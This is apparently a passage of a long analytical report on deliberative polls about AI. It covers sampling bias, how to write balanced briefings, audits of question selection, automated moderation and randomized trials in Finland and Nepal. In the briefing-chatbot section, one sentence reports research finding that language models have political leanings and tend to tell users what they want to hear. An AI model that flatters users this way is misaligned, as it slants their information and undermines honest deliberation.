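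Serban's *Deliberating AI in India* gives recruitment figures for a national deliberation in India whose proposals match those of the 2024 poll. Of the 1,068 respondents to the baseline survey, 570 (53%) were in the treatment and control groups, a much larger share than the 33.5% who were interested in 2023. After deliberation, 271 completed the survey. It isn't clear whether the 271 include members of the control group. If they do, fewer than 271 Indians deliberated.

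The Indian sample for the 2025 wearables poll is the hardest to accept as representative of the country, though the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab describes it that way. The 261 participants were 61.8% male and 32 years old on average, and they deliberated only in Hindi, which is not the first language of most Indians. About 45% were graduates, and 17.6% lived in rural areas, compared with nearly two-thirds of Indians. The control group was also 61.8% male (an appendix labels the figure as the share of women, evidently by mistake). The exact match suggests that the lab weighted both groups to the same target, one with too many men to represent Indian adults.

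The American sample for the same poll resembles the country's population much more closely. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab reports that 50.9% of the 319 participants were women, 24.3% lived in rural areas and 33.8% had at least a four-year degree. More than half spent no time using AI for work or school on a typical day, while 36.8% of the Indian participants spent one to three hours.

This makes the two countries hard to compare. After deliberating, 50.0% of Indian participants and 19.6% of Americans supported letting the AI assistant decide how people may use the glasses in public. Some of that gap may well be a national difference, but some may arise because the poll compared young, mostly urban Indians who use AI heavily with a broad range of Americans. The poll can't separate the two explanations. Within the Indian sample, the lab found no significant differences in average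 ratings by gender, age or urban and rural residence, which suggests that better weighting on these traits would change little. However, the rural share is equivalent to 46 people and the share aged 65 or over to six, so the lab could have detected only large differences. A company launching AI glasses in India could reasonably treat the result as the considered opinion of Hindi-speaking internet users, who may be its first customers.

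### Comparing participants with people who stayed away

To show that its participants were typical, the lab mainly compares them with the control group. In 2023, the two groups were similar in gender and age in every country. Before deliberation, their ratings differed significantly on one proposal in the United States, two in Spain, three in Brazil and more than three in Germany. In the wearables poll, the American groups differed on two proposals and the Indian groups on none, although the Indian participants had somewhat more education than the control group.

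These checks are useful because they might have revealed that only the most enthusiastic volunteers turned up. But in 2023 the control group was also made up of volunteers from the same panels. If AI enthusiasts were more likely to volunteer, both groups would contain too many of them and would still match.

YouGov's existing interviews should allow a more demanding check. The baseline opinions of the 10,868 people it interviewed who did not express interest in the event could be compared with the participants'. This would show whether people who volunteer to discuss AI start out with different views. The EuroPolis organizers made this kind of comparison in 2009 and found only small differences. The comparison cannot cover people outside the panel, so the lab would also need a random survey that asked some of the same questions.

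Random selection would reach those people, but they could still decline. For Climate Assembly UK, organizers invited everyone in 30,000 randomly chosen households, about 60,000 eligible people, to fill 110 places. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020) compares the volunteers with 1,915 respondents to the European Social Survey and estimates that highly educated, older, urban, male and non-white people were more likely to accept, and that education had the strongest effect. Assemblies therefore also end up with volunteers, so the two methods differ partly in degree.

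Random selection lets organizers know whom they invited and estimate who tends to refuse. The same paper uses those estimates to adjust the final lottery. For example, if graduates are three times as likely as other people to accept, the lottery can give each graduate in the pool roughly a third of the chance that others get. Everyone then has nearly the same overall chance of a seat, and the organizers don't have to count 26 people three times each. But the adjustment works only for traits they have measured, so enthusiasm for AI could distort this sample as well.

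It is still uncertain how much the source of recruits changes the results of a deliberative poll. *Online Deliberation Design* (2013) reports that no known study had systematically compared random with nonrandom recruitment for online deliberation. It also describes an online dialogue that the US Environmental Protection Agency ran in 2000. The self-selected participants were unusually heavy internet users but had diverse interests and attitudes toward the agency. Such a group may well supply most of the arguments the public would make, but it is a weaker basis for estimating what percentage of the public would accept them.

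Organizers of the next AI poll could test this directly in at least one country. They would recruit half the sample from an opt-in panel and half by random invitation, lend equipment to anyone who needed it, and mix the two halves in the same rooms. If the two halves gave similar ratings both before and after deliberation, the cheaper panel would be good enough for that country and topic. But with 200 people in each half, the margin of error on the difference would be about 10 points, so the test would detect the 12-point error in the raking example but could easily miss a 5-point error.

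## Turning AI design choices into balanced briefing materials

In these polls, other people write the proposals that participants rate and choose the arguments they read beforehand. If those arguments are slanted, even a perfect sample will give a misleading result. Writing the arguments starts from a decision that a company's designers have to make anyway, such as whether a chatbot should remember what a user told it last week.

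### From a design choice to three proposals

A chatbot that remembers earlier conversations can give more useful answers, but it has to store what people told it. Engineers have to settle many details, including how long to store conversations, whether memory is on by default and whether the company may train later models on what users wrote. Participants could not have worked through all these details in a weekend. The 2023 poll's schedule had 3.8 hours of room time for 38 proposals on twelve topics. Participants also had to hear instructions and write questions for the experts in that time, which left about 15 minutes per topic, or less than five per proposal.

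The organizers reduced memory to three proposals, which Chang and colleagues list. In each, the chatbot uses past conversations "to offer the best user experience", but the conditions differ:

1. even if the user is not informed
2. if the user is informed
3. if the user is informed and can access and delete the chat history

Because each version adds protection to the one before, comparing the ratings gives a rough idea of how much the added protection matters. After deliberating, 25% to 38% of participants favored uninformed use, depending on the country, compared with 74% to 84% for informed use and 78% to 88% for the last version. Most of the increase came from telling users. The last version adds both access and deletion, so the ratings don't separate their effects.

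The platform shows each proposal with arguments for and against it. Chang and colleagues print the proposals but not the arguments, so the ones below are invented to show what a balanced set might contain.

| Use of past conversations | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| User not informed | People get better answers without having to read a notice or change a setting. | People may mention an illness or a debt without realizing that the chatbot will remember it. |
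| User informed | People who know about the memory can decide what to tell the chatbot. | Many people click through notices, and those who regret a message cannot take it back. |
| User informed, with access and deletion | People can check what the chatbot remembers and remove what they regret. | Other people who use the same phone can read the history too. If the company has already trained a model on a chat, deleting the chat does not undo the training. |

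The wording of the proposals also needs checking. All three include the phrase "to offer the best user experience," which is an argument in favor, and none mentions a drawback. There was also no proposal that chatbots should not use past conversations at all. The next topic included something close to it, a proposal to prioritize standardized responses that do not rely on user data, which 57% to 65% of participants supported, depending on the country. Meta's *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI* reports an "overwhelming consensus" for using past conversations as long as users are aware. That is a fair summary of the ratings for that one proposal, but at least 31% of participants in every country must have supported both it and the proposal for standardized responses.

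Meta explains on the same page that it deliberately limited the 2023 poll to values because the technology was changing so quickly. An engineer therefore cannot use the results to decide whether memory should be on by default. The 2024 poll addressed memory more directly. According to CDDRL, participants preferred agents that let users actively choose what the agent remembers over agents that remember by default or ask only once.

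### Who drafts and who vets

Several organizations shaped the 2023 materials. Chang and colleagues write that the Stanford lab directed the design in collaboration with Meta and the Behavioural Insights Team, while the Behavioural Insights Team describes itself as having designed and delivered the event. It matters who writes the first draft, because reviewers tend to correct the arguments in front of them and may not notice one that is missing. Gelauff and colleagues see a use for generative AI in drafting agendas for human experts to vet. This would save time, but the experts would still start from someone else's list. (How far a sponsor can influence the agenda is a separate question.)

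An advisory committee then vets the draft. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab says the reviewers for the 2025 Industry-Wide Forum included the Collective Intelligence Project, the Center for Democracy and Technology (an American digital rights nonprofit), and academics from Ashoka University and the Institute of Technology in Jodhpur. Including Indian as well as American reviewers is a sensible precaution, since Americans may not think of arguments that are obvious in India.

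Some of the reviewers also sat on the expert panels, and in 2023 the committee supplied many of the panelists. Their knowledge of the materials helps, but a panel drawn from the committee will probably miss any argument the committee overlooked. Organizers could reserve a seat or two for critics who had no part in the vetting.

The briefing for the 2025 wearables poll defined frontier AI and AI wearables, described uses and limitations, and then presented the proposals with their pros and cons, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab. Participants could also watch video versions during the event, which helps people who find reading difficult. But a video based on a balanced text can still be unbalanced if, say, it shows glasses reading a menu aloud to a blind man but never filming strangers on a bus. The organizers also decide which arguments appear on the main screen and which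 appear only when participants click "View details". The committee therefore needs to approve the finished videos and screens in every language, as well as the text.

### Balance, accuracy, neutrality and completeness

A briefing on a proposal is balanced if it gives similar prominence to the strongest arguments that informed supporters and opponents would make, so that people on each side recognize their own case.

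| Property | What it requires | How a briefing on chatbot memory could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Balance | The strongest case for and against, with similar prominence | It gives three detailed benefits and one vague worry about privacy. |
| Accuracy | True factual statements | It claims that deleting a chat removes it from a model already trained on it. |
| Neutrality | Wording, order and images that do not favor an answer | The proposal itself promises "the best user experience". |
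| Completeness | Every consideration and option that matters to the public | It leaves out people who share a phone. |

A briefing that contains only true statements can still be badly unbalanced if the writers leave out true statements that favor one side. Balance doesn't require the same number of arguments on each side or equal space for false claims. If the evidence on a factual point is one-sided, the writers should say so and present both sides of the debate about what to do.

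Each property also needs a different check. Subject experts can verify accuracy. To test balance, organizers can ask committed supporters whether they would use the "for" arguments themselves, and ask opponents the same about the "against" arguments. Completeness is harder for a committee to judge, since its members may not know what worries people unlike themselves.

In *Rules Before Oracles*, Syed, Zanker and Silaghi (2026) study online polls in which voters submit more arguments than anyone can read, so some mechanism has to choose what each voter sees. In their view, that choice "acquires a large share of the decision". They propose measuring completeness as the share of the distinct reasons in play that appear in the selection a voter sees. In their simulations, when a coordinated group flooded the poll with submissions that all gave the same reason, completeness fell from 0.81 to 0.34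 under the simplest weighting of arguments.

Organizers of a deliberative poll could use the same measure on their briefing. Suppose that interviews in two countries turn up ten distinct reasons for or against chatbot memory. People in country A mention six of them and people in country B seven, with three in common. If the briefing includes all six from A and five of the seven from B, it covers eight of the ten, or 80%, and may have four reasons for and four against. But it covers 100% of the reasons people gave in A and only 71% of those in B, so participants in B would deliberate without two of the reasons raised in their own country.

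### Arguments that matter in only one country

Suppose one of the missing reasons in country B is that families often share a phone, so a chatbot that remembers a daughter's questions about contraception may reveal them to her parents. Nobody raised this point in country A, where nearly everyone has their own phone.

If the organizers put this argument in both briefings, participants in A spend some of their few minutes on a problem they don't have. If they put it only in B's, each public gets a briefing suited to its own situation, but a lower rating in B could come from the extra argument as much as from any difference in values. The best compromise is probably to give all countries a common core of arguments, add a short national supplement for each, and publish both so readers can see what differed.

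Wording can cause similar trouble. In 2023, participants rated a proposal that chatbots take viewpoints from institutions in the user's own country "regardless of their human rights records or treatment of marginalized groups". Another version made an exception for perspectives inconsistent with fundamental human rights. After deliberation, support ranged across countries from 30% to 44% for the first version and from 61% to 70% for the second. Chang and colleagues conclude that participants cared most about whether the institutions respected human rights.

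The wording may explain a good part of this gap. "Regardless" implies that there is something bad to disregard. When a separate question asked about national organizations as sources without mentioning human rights, 51% to 69% approved. Support was also high, at 62% to 75%, for citing local media and national guidance "even if it contradicts the chatbot maker's values", which would mean disregarding only a company's opinion.

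The two versions also differ in that the first concerns an organization's record and the second concerns what it says. A government that jails journalists may still publish a good vaccination schedule. Someone who rejected the first version may have wanted chatbots to ignore that government altogether, or only what it says about journalists.

A balanced briefing would need the best case for the unpopular proposal that chatbots should repeat official national guidance. Supporters could argue that a foreign company has no business deciding which of a country's institutions are fit to quote, and that users need to know what their own authorities recommend even if they distrust them. Opponents could argue that a chatbot lends credibility to official claims about a persecuted minority by repeating them. Organizers could make the proposals more neutral by first asking whether a chatbot should report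 national guidance and name its source, and then asking what it should leave out. In countries where criticizing the government is dangerous, they may struggle to find local reviewers willing to write the opposing case.

### Options left off the list

*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) includes the criticism that participants in a deliberative poll still choose from a limited set of options fixed in advance. Bacchi (2024), in *Citizens assemblies and WPR some thoughts*, objects more broadly that a deliberative forum's recommendations will reflect how its organizers framed the problem. For example, the public announcement of the 2023 poll, Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum on Generative AI*, invited people to discuss "how tech companies should develop AI chatbots", which assumes that companies should develop them.

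In the wearables poll's three proposals, AI glasses would decide for themselves what to capture, ask the wearer first, or capture only on command. All three assume that people will wear glasses that can record. After deliberating, 85.5% of American participants supported capture only on command, yet only 35.8% thought the glasses would improve their ability to do what they want in daily life. Someone who would prefer that nobody wore such glasses could still give the strictest rule a 10 as the least bad option. A company can use the 85.5% to decide how to build the glasses, but not as evidence that people want them.

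Because participants rate each proposal separately, an opponent of the product can at least give all of them a 0. Organizers would learn more if every topic included a proposal that companies not offer the feature at all. The 2023 poll had a similar proposal on romance with chatbots, which was to train them to limit conversations to friendly companionship. It was the most popular proposal on that topic in every country, with support from between 73% and 78% of participants. Bacchi's objection would remain even with a longer list, since somebody still has to decide that chatbots are the subject.

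Participants may also misjudge an option because they have never used the technology. Some participants in the wearables poll reasoned that society had already adapted to smartphones that record and that similar etiquette would apply to glasses. They may be right, but people can usually see when someone is pointing a phone at them. When the lab asked participants to imagine a world ten years from now in which AI glasses are common, 82.6% supported capture only on command, nearly the same as for the present. Participants may hold this view on principle, or they may have found it hard to picture that world.

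Chatbots are easier to try. In 2023, the share of participants who had used one rose by 7 to 12 points between the two surveys, so some apparently first tried one around the time of the event. For glasses, organizers could lend out a few pairs or film an unedited demonstration that includes mistakes and the reactions of people nearby.

### From the rooms' questions to the expert panel

Participants can question the experts about what the briefing left out. On the platform, each person in a room can submit one question. The group then ranks the questions, suggests improvements and votes on which two to send. Someone then has to choose among the questions from all the rooms. In 2023, participants in the four countries deliberated separately but put their questions to an international panel, so the choice of questions affected what participants in all four countries heard.

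*Question the Questions* (De, Gelauff and colleagues, 2025) audited how questions were chosen for 12 panels, four of them from the 2023 and 2024 AI polls. It used the standard of justified representation, a concept from the mathematical study of voting. Under this standard, if a panel answers k questions out of n, any group of n/k people who want to know much the same thing deserves to have one of the k questions address it. For the first 2023 panel, where 293 questions were submitted and 11 were asked, such a group would have about 27 people.

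De and colleagues used a language model to turn each question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measured how close the lists are to find out who wants to know the same thing. They assume people are happiest with a question close to their own. A group is overlooked if some unasked question is closer to every member's own question than any question the panel heard is to any member's. The table converts their scores into the size of the largest overlooked group. A slate (the set of questions put to the panel) passes if that group is too small to deserve a question.

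| Panel | Submitted | Asked | Group that deserves a question | Moderator's slate | Random slate | Average AI-written slate | Best choice of participants' own questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, first | 293 | 11 | 27 | 60 | 34 | 28 | 7 |
| 2023, second | 272 | 9 | 30 | 25 | 36 | 32 | 8 |
| 2024, first | 164 | 8 | 21 | 26 | 25 | 19 | 5 |
| 2024, second | 175 | 10 | 18 | 14 | 22 | 14 | 5 |

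The human moderators' slates failed in half of the 12 panels. In the first 2023 panel, the moderator did much worse than a random draw. The audit may slightly understate moderators' performance, because they sometimes read out several similar questions together and it counts only one of each set. De and colleagues conclude that AI-written slates consistently beat the moderators' choices. The best of 100 attempts by OpenAI's GPT-4o did so in all four panels in the table, but the average AI-written slate did worse than the moderator's in the second 2023 panel.

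The lab has since built the method into its platform, where an organizer can produce a slate within minutes and send participants straight to the plenary session. The software can select participants' own questions or write new ones that merge similar questions. Merged questions read better and are easier to produce quickly for a large event. However, *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) cites evidence that AI summaries of deliberations under-represent minority voices. Participants may also trust the process more if they hear a question that one of them wrote. When there is time to compute it, the best selection of participants' own questions seems preferable, and it also overlooked the fewest people in these four panels.

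A slate can pass the audit and still omit a country's concerns. If 20 Brazilians share a worry that nobody else has, they fall short of the 27 needed. De and colleagues validated their similarity measure on pairs of questions from Quora, which doesn't show that it works equally well across languages. If the software places two unrelated German questions closer together than a German and a Spanish question with the same meaning, it will group people by language instead of by concern. Organizers of an international panel should audit the slate for each country separately and perhaps guarantee each one a question.

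### What participants learned

The surveys include a few factual questions, and the 2023 briefing materials contained all the answers. Participants did best on vocabulary. In the 2025 wearables poll, the share of Americans who picked the accurate description of frontier AI rose from 51.2% to 78.7%. The table shows one question on what it means for a chatbot to hallucinate (present false information as fact) and another on the data that language models use.

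| Sample | Hallucinations, before | Hallucinations, after | Data used, before | Data used, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil, 2023 | 25.3% | 32.7% | 22.9% | 27.3% |
| Germany, 2023 | 39.5% | 60.0% | 27.7% | 41.3% |
| Spain, 2023 | 29.1% | 45.5% | 12.9% | 21.2% |
| United States, 2023 | 34.0% | 49.6% | 19.5% | 24.4% |
| United States, 2025 | 38.4% | 55.0% | 12.0% | 13.4% |

The increase from 12.0% to 13.4% could easily be due to chance. The share of Americans who knew how AI models learn rose only from 40.0% to 47.2%. The lab concludes that deliberation clarified definitions but did not necessarily improve people's understanding of how AI works.

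Participants can judge some proposals, such as whether a chatbot should flirt, without knowing how models learn. But people who don't know that companies may train models on users' conversations could easily overestimate what a right to delete gives them. A briefing on that proposal should explain this in a sentence beside the proposal, where participants will see it during discussion, and the survey should test whether they understood it.

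The 2023 results also suggest that the briefing worked less well in Brazil. Averaged over all five questions, correct answers rose by 11.4 points in Germany and 9.5 in both Spain and the United States, but by only 3.7 in Brazil. The share of Brazilians who could define how chatbots work fell slightly. The Portuguese text may have been harder to follow, or Brazilians may have spent less time on it. Organizers could find out by first testing the materials on a few dozen people in each language.

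### Briefing people about AI through AI

Before the wearables poll, 56.5% of the American participants used a chatbot that the lab had restricted to the briefing materials. The chatbot lets people ask about a word they don't know without embarrassment, and someone who would never finish a long document may be willing to ask a few questions about it.

The restriction keeps out material that the committee hasn't vetted, but it doesn't guarantee balance. If a participant asks why anyone would want glasses that record all the time, an honest answer contains only arguments in favor. The chatbot also chooses which arguments to mention first and how to phrase them, so every user gets a slightly different briefing, and the committee can't approve those answers in advance. Syed and colleagues would keep language models out of deciding what voters see, partly because other researchers have found that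 such models have political leanings and tend to tell users what they want to hear.

In a poll about AI, a briefing chatbot is itself an example of the technology participants are asked to consider. How quickly and clearly it answers may affect how much they trust AI assistants before they have discussed any proposal. If the chatbot is more popular in one country than in another, participants in the two countries are briefed somewhat differently.

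*DeliberationBench* (2026), a benchmark for how language models influence users' views, uses deliberative polls as an example of influence that people often consider beneficial. That comparison would become circular if a language model had helped to shape the participants' views. The lab could limit this problem by having the committee review a sample of the chatbot's answers and by programming the chatbot to include the main counterargument whenever it gives an argument. The lab could also offer the chatbot to a random half of participants to measure its effect. Comparing people who used it with people who didn't would be misleading, because those who chose to use it probably already liked AI more.

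The same kind of experiment would show how much the content of a briefing matters. Gelauff and colleagues suggest that future online polls could isolate the influence of reading materials. They describe an experiment in Norway by Arnesen and colleagues in which two groups discussed different topics, which measures the effect of deliberating on a topic but not of a particular argument. The platform can already give different groups of rooms different agendas, so organizers could include the argument about shared phones in only half of the rooms.

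With 400 participants in a country, such a test could reliably detect a difference of about one point on the 0 to 10 scale, assuming ratings typically vary by about 3 points from person to person and are modestly similar within rooms. Support for using past conversations without informing users fell by roughly one point in total in 2023, so a single argument would probably have a smaller effect. Pooling four countries with 400 participants each would lower the detectable difference to about half a point.

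## Small groups run by an automated moderator

All participants get the same arguments in the briefing, but each discusses them in a room with only a few other people. Based on the hours that Gelauff and colleagues list, rooms in each of the four AI polls held an average of 10 or 11 people at a time. The automated moderator runs every discussion.

Besides costing less, an automated moderator applies the same rules in every country. Human moderators in São Paulo and Berlin will differ in patience and charm, and the effect could be mistaken for a difference between Brazilians and Germans. However, the same rules don't always have the same effect everywhere.

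### A session from arrival to the last vote

A few minutes before the start, a link appears on each participant's session page. The software then randomly assigns those who have arrived to rooms. Once enough people are present, an administrator can start the room. Participants get instructions for using the platform and then introduce themselves, which also lets them practice using the speaking button. Each agenda item opens with a recorded audio prompt, and the arguments for and against appear beside the video.

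All microphones start muted. A participant who wants to talk clicks "Request to Speak". If nobody else is speaking, her microphone turns on, her picture grows and a 45-second countdown begins. Otherwise she joins a queue that everyone can see. When her turn ends, the next person in the queue starts, and she can rejoin at the back. Anyone can also interrupt by talking over the speaker for 15 seconds, which pauses the speaker's countdown. The interrupter then has to wait 15 seconds before interrupting again. People use interruptions to report sound problems or ask for an urgent clarification.

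If nobody speaks for 20 seconds, a prompt to speak appears on every screen. (*Estimating Contribution Quality in Online Deliberations Using a Large Language Model* (2024) gives 30 seconds, and organizers can change the setting.) If one person has been silent for about 180 seconds, a prompt appears only on that person's screen, to avoid singling them out in front of the group. Some prompts contain a general question, some include the participant's name, and others quote the argument the group seems to have discussed least.

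In a room of ten, 180 seconds is a short time to go without speaking. If everyone took full 45-second turns in rotation, each person would wait 6 minutes and 45 seconds between turns. Everyone could therefore get prompts even in a perfectly equal discussion, so a prompt is poor evidence that someone has been left out.

Any participant can click "Move On" to start a private vote on whether to go to the next item. The vote passes if more than half of those who answer agree, with at least two in favor. If only three of ten people answer, two of them can end discussion of the item for everyone. The software reminds the group about moving on at 90% and 100% of the item's allotted time, and moves the group to the next item at 120%. The last item gets no extra time.

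Before each item, the software divides the remaining time among the remaining items, so a group that talks for as long as it can on the early items has less time for the later ones. The table shows the times for a group that has 40 minutes for four equally weighted items and never votes to move on.

| Item | Time allotted when it starts | Time actually used |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:00 | 12:00 |
| 2 | 9:20 | 11:12 |
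| 3 | 8:24 | 10:05 |
| 4 | 6:43 | 6:43 |

The last proposal gets little more than half as much time as the first. If groups in one country usually run to the time limit and groups in another usually vote to move on early, participants in the two countries would rate the last proposal after quite different amounts of discussion. Organizers could reduce the problem by varying the order of proposals between groups, and could publish the average time each country spent on each proposal.

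### Ranking the questions

Participants spend the final 15 minutes writing and ranking questions for the experts. The platform shows each person the questions in a different random order, so that no question benefits from being at the top of everyone's list.

The platform combines the rankings using a Borda score. In the standard version, if there are n questions, each participant's favorite gets n − 1 points, the next gets n − 2, and so on down to zero for the last. A question's score is the sum of its points from all participants.

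Suppose ten people rank three questions about AI glasses: (A) who can see the recordings, (B) how bystanders can refuse to be recorded, and (C) what the glasses will cost.

| Ranking | People | Points for A | Points for B | Points for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B, then C | 6 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| B, then C, then A | 4 | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| Total | 10 | 12 | 14 | 4 |

B wins because nobody ranked it last, even though six of the ten people preferred A. A Borda score favors questions that most of the group finds acceptable over questions that a bare majority loves and everyone else dislikes.

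The first ranking only sets the order in which the group edits the questions, so that it gets to the most popular ones before time runs out. About three minutes before the end, participants rank the questions again to choose one for the panel, then once more to choose another. The extra ranking helps prevent the group from sending two versions of the same question. In the example, once B has been chosen, A beats C by six points to four. Organizers then select or merge questions from all the rooms for the plenary session.

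### How much ten people can say in an hour

In a one-hour session, questions take 15 minutes and instructions about five, which leaves 40 minutes for discussion. That is enough for at most 53 full turns of 45 seconds. The number of turns each person gets depends heavily on the size of the group, and in a group of ten it is about five.

| People in the room | Full turns each | Speaking time each |
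|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6.7 | 5:00 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 4:00 |
| 15 | 3.6 | 2:40 |

These are upper limits, because topic videos, audio prompts and pauses between speakers also take up part of the 40 minutes. When people finish early, there is time for more turns, but the total talking time stays the same.

With four proposals on the agenda, a room of ten has time for about 13 full turns on each, so each person speaks roughly once per proposal. An argument, an objection and a reply use three of the 13. The visible queue makes such exchanges harder, since someone who wants to answer a point may have to wait while several others talk about something else. Organizers can lengthen the turns, but then fewer people will get to speak on each proposal.

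### Equal chances, equal time and equal influence

Discussion is on equal terms when everyone can join in as easily as anyone else and the group judges what people say by its content, not by who they are. Participants need not all speak for the same amount of time, since someone who agrees with the last speaker may have nothing to add.

| | What it means | How organizers can measure it | What the platform does about it |
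|---|---|---|---|
| Equal chances to speak | Everyone can get a turn under the same conditions | Waiting times, connection failures, survey answers | One queue and one time limit for all |
| Equal speaking time | Everyone talks for a similar share of the discussion | Seconds of speech per person and per social group | Prompts for quiet people, but no limit on the number of turns |
| Equal influence | Reasons carry the same weight whoever gives them | Transcripts matched with changes of opinion | Nothing directly |

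The queue equalizes speaking time only among people who use it. If all ten people in a room keep asking to speak, they get about five turns each. If only three do, those three can have about 18 turns each without breaking any rule. The platform's designers also tried a weighted queue, which was slightly more equitable but harder for participants to follow. Early testing showed a preference for the visible queue, so the designers accepted slightly less equal speaking time in exchange for a procedure that people can check.

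The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab reports that over 90% of American participants in the 2025 wearables poll agreed that the platform gave everyone the opportunity to take part. This is good evidence that participants thought everyone had an equal chance to speak, but it doesn't show who actually spoke. Most EuroPolis participants also thought their groups had been equal, but recordings of some groups showed otherwise.

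The wearables poll also lacked the platform's main way of getting quiet participants to speak. Gelauff and colleagues disclose that from February 2025 to February 2026, speaking prompts did not appear on participants' screens, although the platform's logs recorded them as shown. Both AI polls of November 2025 took place in that period. The lab's report on the American wearables participants nevertheless lists nudging people to speak as one of the platform's functions. The logs from these polls cannot be used to measure the effect of prompts, because no participant saw one.

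The logs from earlier events allow a better test. Since 2022 the software has randomly skipped some prompts, typically 15%, so researchers can compare people who received a prompt with people who were due one but didn't get it. If 30% of the first group and 20% of the second asked to speak within a minute, the prompt would have led about one in ten recipients to ask. The lab could publish this figure for each language.

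Averages for men and women, or for people with and without degrees, can hide a few dominant speakers. *Equality of Participation Online Versus Face to Face* (Showers, Tindall and Davies, 2015) compared online with face-to-face discussion among English speakers with internet access, at an event unconnected with Meta's forums. Participation was no less equal online by gender, age or education. But Black participants seemed to contribute relatively less online and white participants more, and participation was much less equal among individuals online. People who contributed more to the online forum also tended to speak more in person. The result may not apply to a live video room with a queue, but it is a good reason to report equality among individuals as well as between demographic groups.

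Transcripts and speaking times from the Stanford platform let researchers check whether some demographic groups speak more than others. Gelauff and colleagues describe a study by Kim (2025), *Do the More Advantaged Dominate Deliberation?*, that matched transcripts and participation data with the speakers' surveys to examine how demographics are related to participation and to changes of opinion. The lab's report on the American wearables participants compares their ratings by gender, age, education and place of residence, but gives no speaking times. Breaking down speaking times in the same way for each country would show whether, for example, women spoke less than men in India but not in the United States. It is harder to establish whether speakers also had equal influence, because researchers have to separate the effect of a good argument from that of a confident speaker.

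### The experiment in Finland

The best test of an automated moderator is to assign people at random to software or to a human and compare the results. Researchers did this in Finland in November 2023, with the help of the national parliament. Grönlund, Herne and colleagues (2024) describe the design in *Eduskunnalle tukea kansalaisaloitteiden käsittelyyn historiallisesta kansalaisparlamentista*, a report on helping parliament handle citizens' initiatives. They invited 30,000 randomly selected Finns, of whom 2,333 volunteered and 671 took part, each for one weekend.

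The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three settings: a hotel in Helsinki with a human moderator, a Zoom call with a human moderator, or the Stanford platform. Groups had about ten people. The same moderators, who had attended four training sessions, worked at the hotel and on Zoom. They were to step in only if the conversation stalled, someone dominated or stayed silent, or people became disrespectful. Everyone received the same briefing and discussed the same four citizens' initiatives, on supervised drug-use rooms, legal cannabis, fuel tax and diesel tax.

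Across the three settings, average support for supervised drug-use rooms rose from 5.5 to 6.2 on a scale from 0 to 10, and support for legalizing cannabis rose from 4.1 to 5.3. Support for moderating fuel tax fell from 7.3 to 6.1, and support for abolishing a tax on diesel vehicles fell from 6.1 to 4.9. Herne and Grönlund report in *Good Deliberation Regardless of Mode* that participants learned in every setting and that their opinions moved in the same direction, with slight differences in degree. They conclude that the setting did not affect the outcomes overall.

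This is strong evidence that automated moderation doesn't reverse the direction in which opinions change, but weaker evidence that the size of the change is the same. If individual changes typically vary by about 3 points, a comparison of two groups of 235 people has a margin of error of at least half a point. The average changes were only 0.7 to 1.2 points, so a meaningful difference could have gone undetected.

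Participants' satisfaction did depend on the setting.

| Setting | Participants | Very satisfied | Very or fairly satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| In person, human moderator | 200 | 70% | 95% |
| Video call, human moderator | 234 | 46% | 93% |
| Stanford platform, automated moderator | 237 | 39% | 83% |

The share of participants who were very satisfied fell by 24 points when the discussions moved online. The people who met in person also had meals together and a night in a hotel, and Gelauff and colleagues admit that they have not been able to reproduce the camaraderie of coffee breaks online. Going from the human moderator on Zoom to the automated platform lowered the share who were very satisfied by only 7 points, but it lowered the share who were at least fairly satisfied by 10, so automation seems to have left more people indifferent or unhappy.

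The comparison can't show whether participants missed having a human moderator or disliked the platform, with its muted microphones and 45-second limit. An experiment that put human moderators on the Stanford platform would distinguish between these explanations.

Participants rated the discussion favorably in all three settings, but on most questions about its quality, ratings were highest in person and lowest with the automated moderator. Averaged over the three settings, participants gave 9.3 out of 10 to the statement that they had enough turns to speak, and 3.5 to the statement that one or more people had dominated too much. *671 Finns took part in the Citizens' Parliament*, published by Sitra, the Finnish innovation fund that helped pay for the event, quotes Grönlund as saying that the setting made no significant difference to opinions or to participants' experience. His own satisfaction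 figures support the claim about opinions better than the claim about experience.

Stanford's own team has reported more favorable comparisons. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* describes a 2021 poll on climate and energy in which 962 Americans deliberated on the platform, and reports that they rated it at least as highly as people had rated projects with human moderators. But those projects had different topics and participants. The Finnish figures deserve more weight because moderators were assigned at random.

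Other evidence suggests that online deliberation need not be much worse than meeting in person when people moderate both. Nesta's *We tested deliberation's biggest assumption. It didn't hold up* reports a 2025 experiment in which the British research foundation randomly assigned 280 people to 36 workshops on AI in public services, half online and half in person. The same core team of facilitators led both. Participants enjoyed the in-person workshops slightly more, rating them 9.26 out of 10 against 8.75 online. Nesta found no significant difference in how participants rated the quality of deliberation or in how far their attitudes moved. However, Nesta was testing its own platform, and quality ratings averaged 4.76 out of 5, which left little room for either format to score higher.

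### Audio-only rooms in Nepal

A trial in Nepal is more relevant than one in Finland to a company that wants to poll users in India or Nigeria, because Finland is rich and well connected, and people there trust institutions more than most. *Nepalis Deliberate* (Reul, Rana and colleagues, 2026) compared deliberation on the Stanford platform with deliberation offline, again by random assignment. In May 2025, 268 people, split into 40 rooms, used the platform to discuss agricultural policy in Nepali in a single 90-minute session. They could hear but not see each other, and the final stage differed from the usual ranking of questions.

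Gelauff and colleagues report that the Finnish findings "mostly hold" in Nepal despite greater technical difficulties. They don't give the size of any difference, so the exceptions could be trivial or large enough to worry an organizer. Gelauff is an author of both works and a designer of the platform.

The speaking prompts were missing from this trial too. If opinions changed on the platform about as much as they did offline, the prompts were evidently not essential to that change. The result doesn't show whether quiet people stayed quiet without them.

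Audio works on a much slower connection than video, so audio-only rooms could include people whom a video poll would exclude. They may also help participants who would rather not show their homes. But participants cannot see each other nod or frown, and they can more easily stop paying attention. If an organizer used audio in one country and video in another, nobody could later tell whether a difference in results came from the format or from national opinion. It would be better to offer audio-only rooms in every country, or to randomly assign some rooms in each country to audio.

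### What depends on the language

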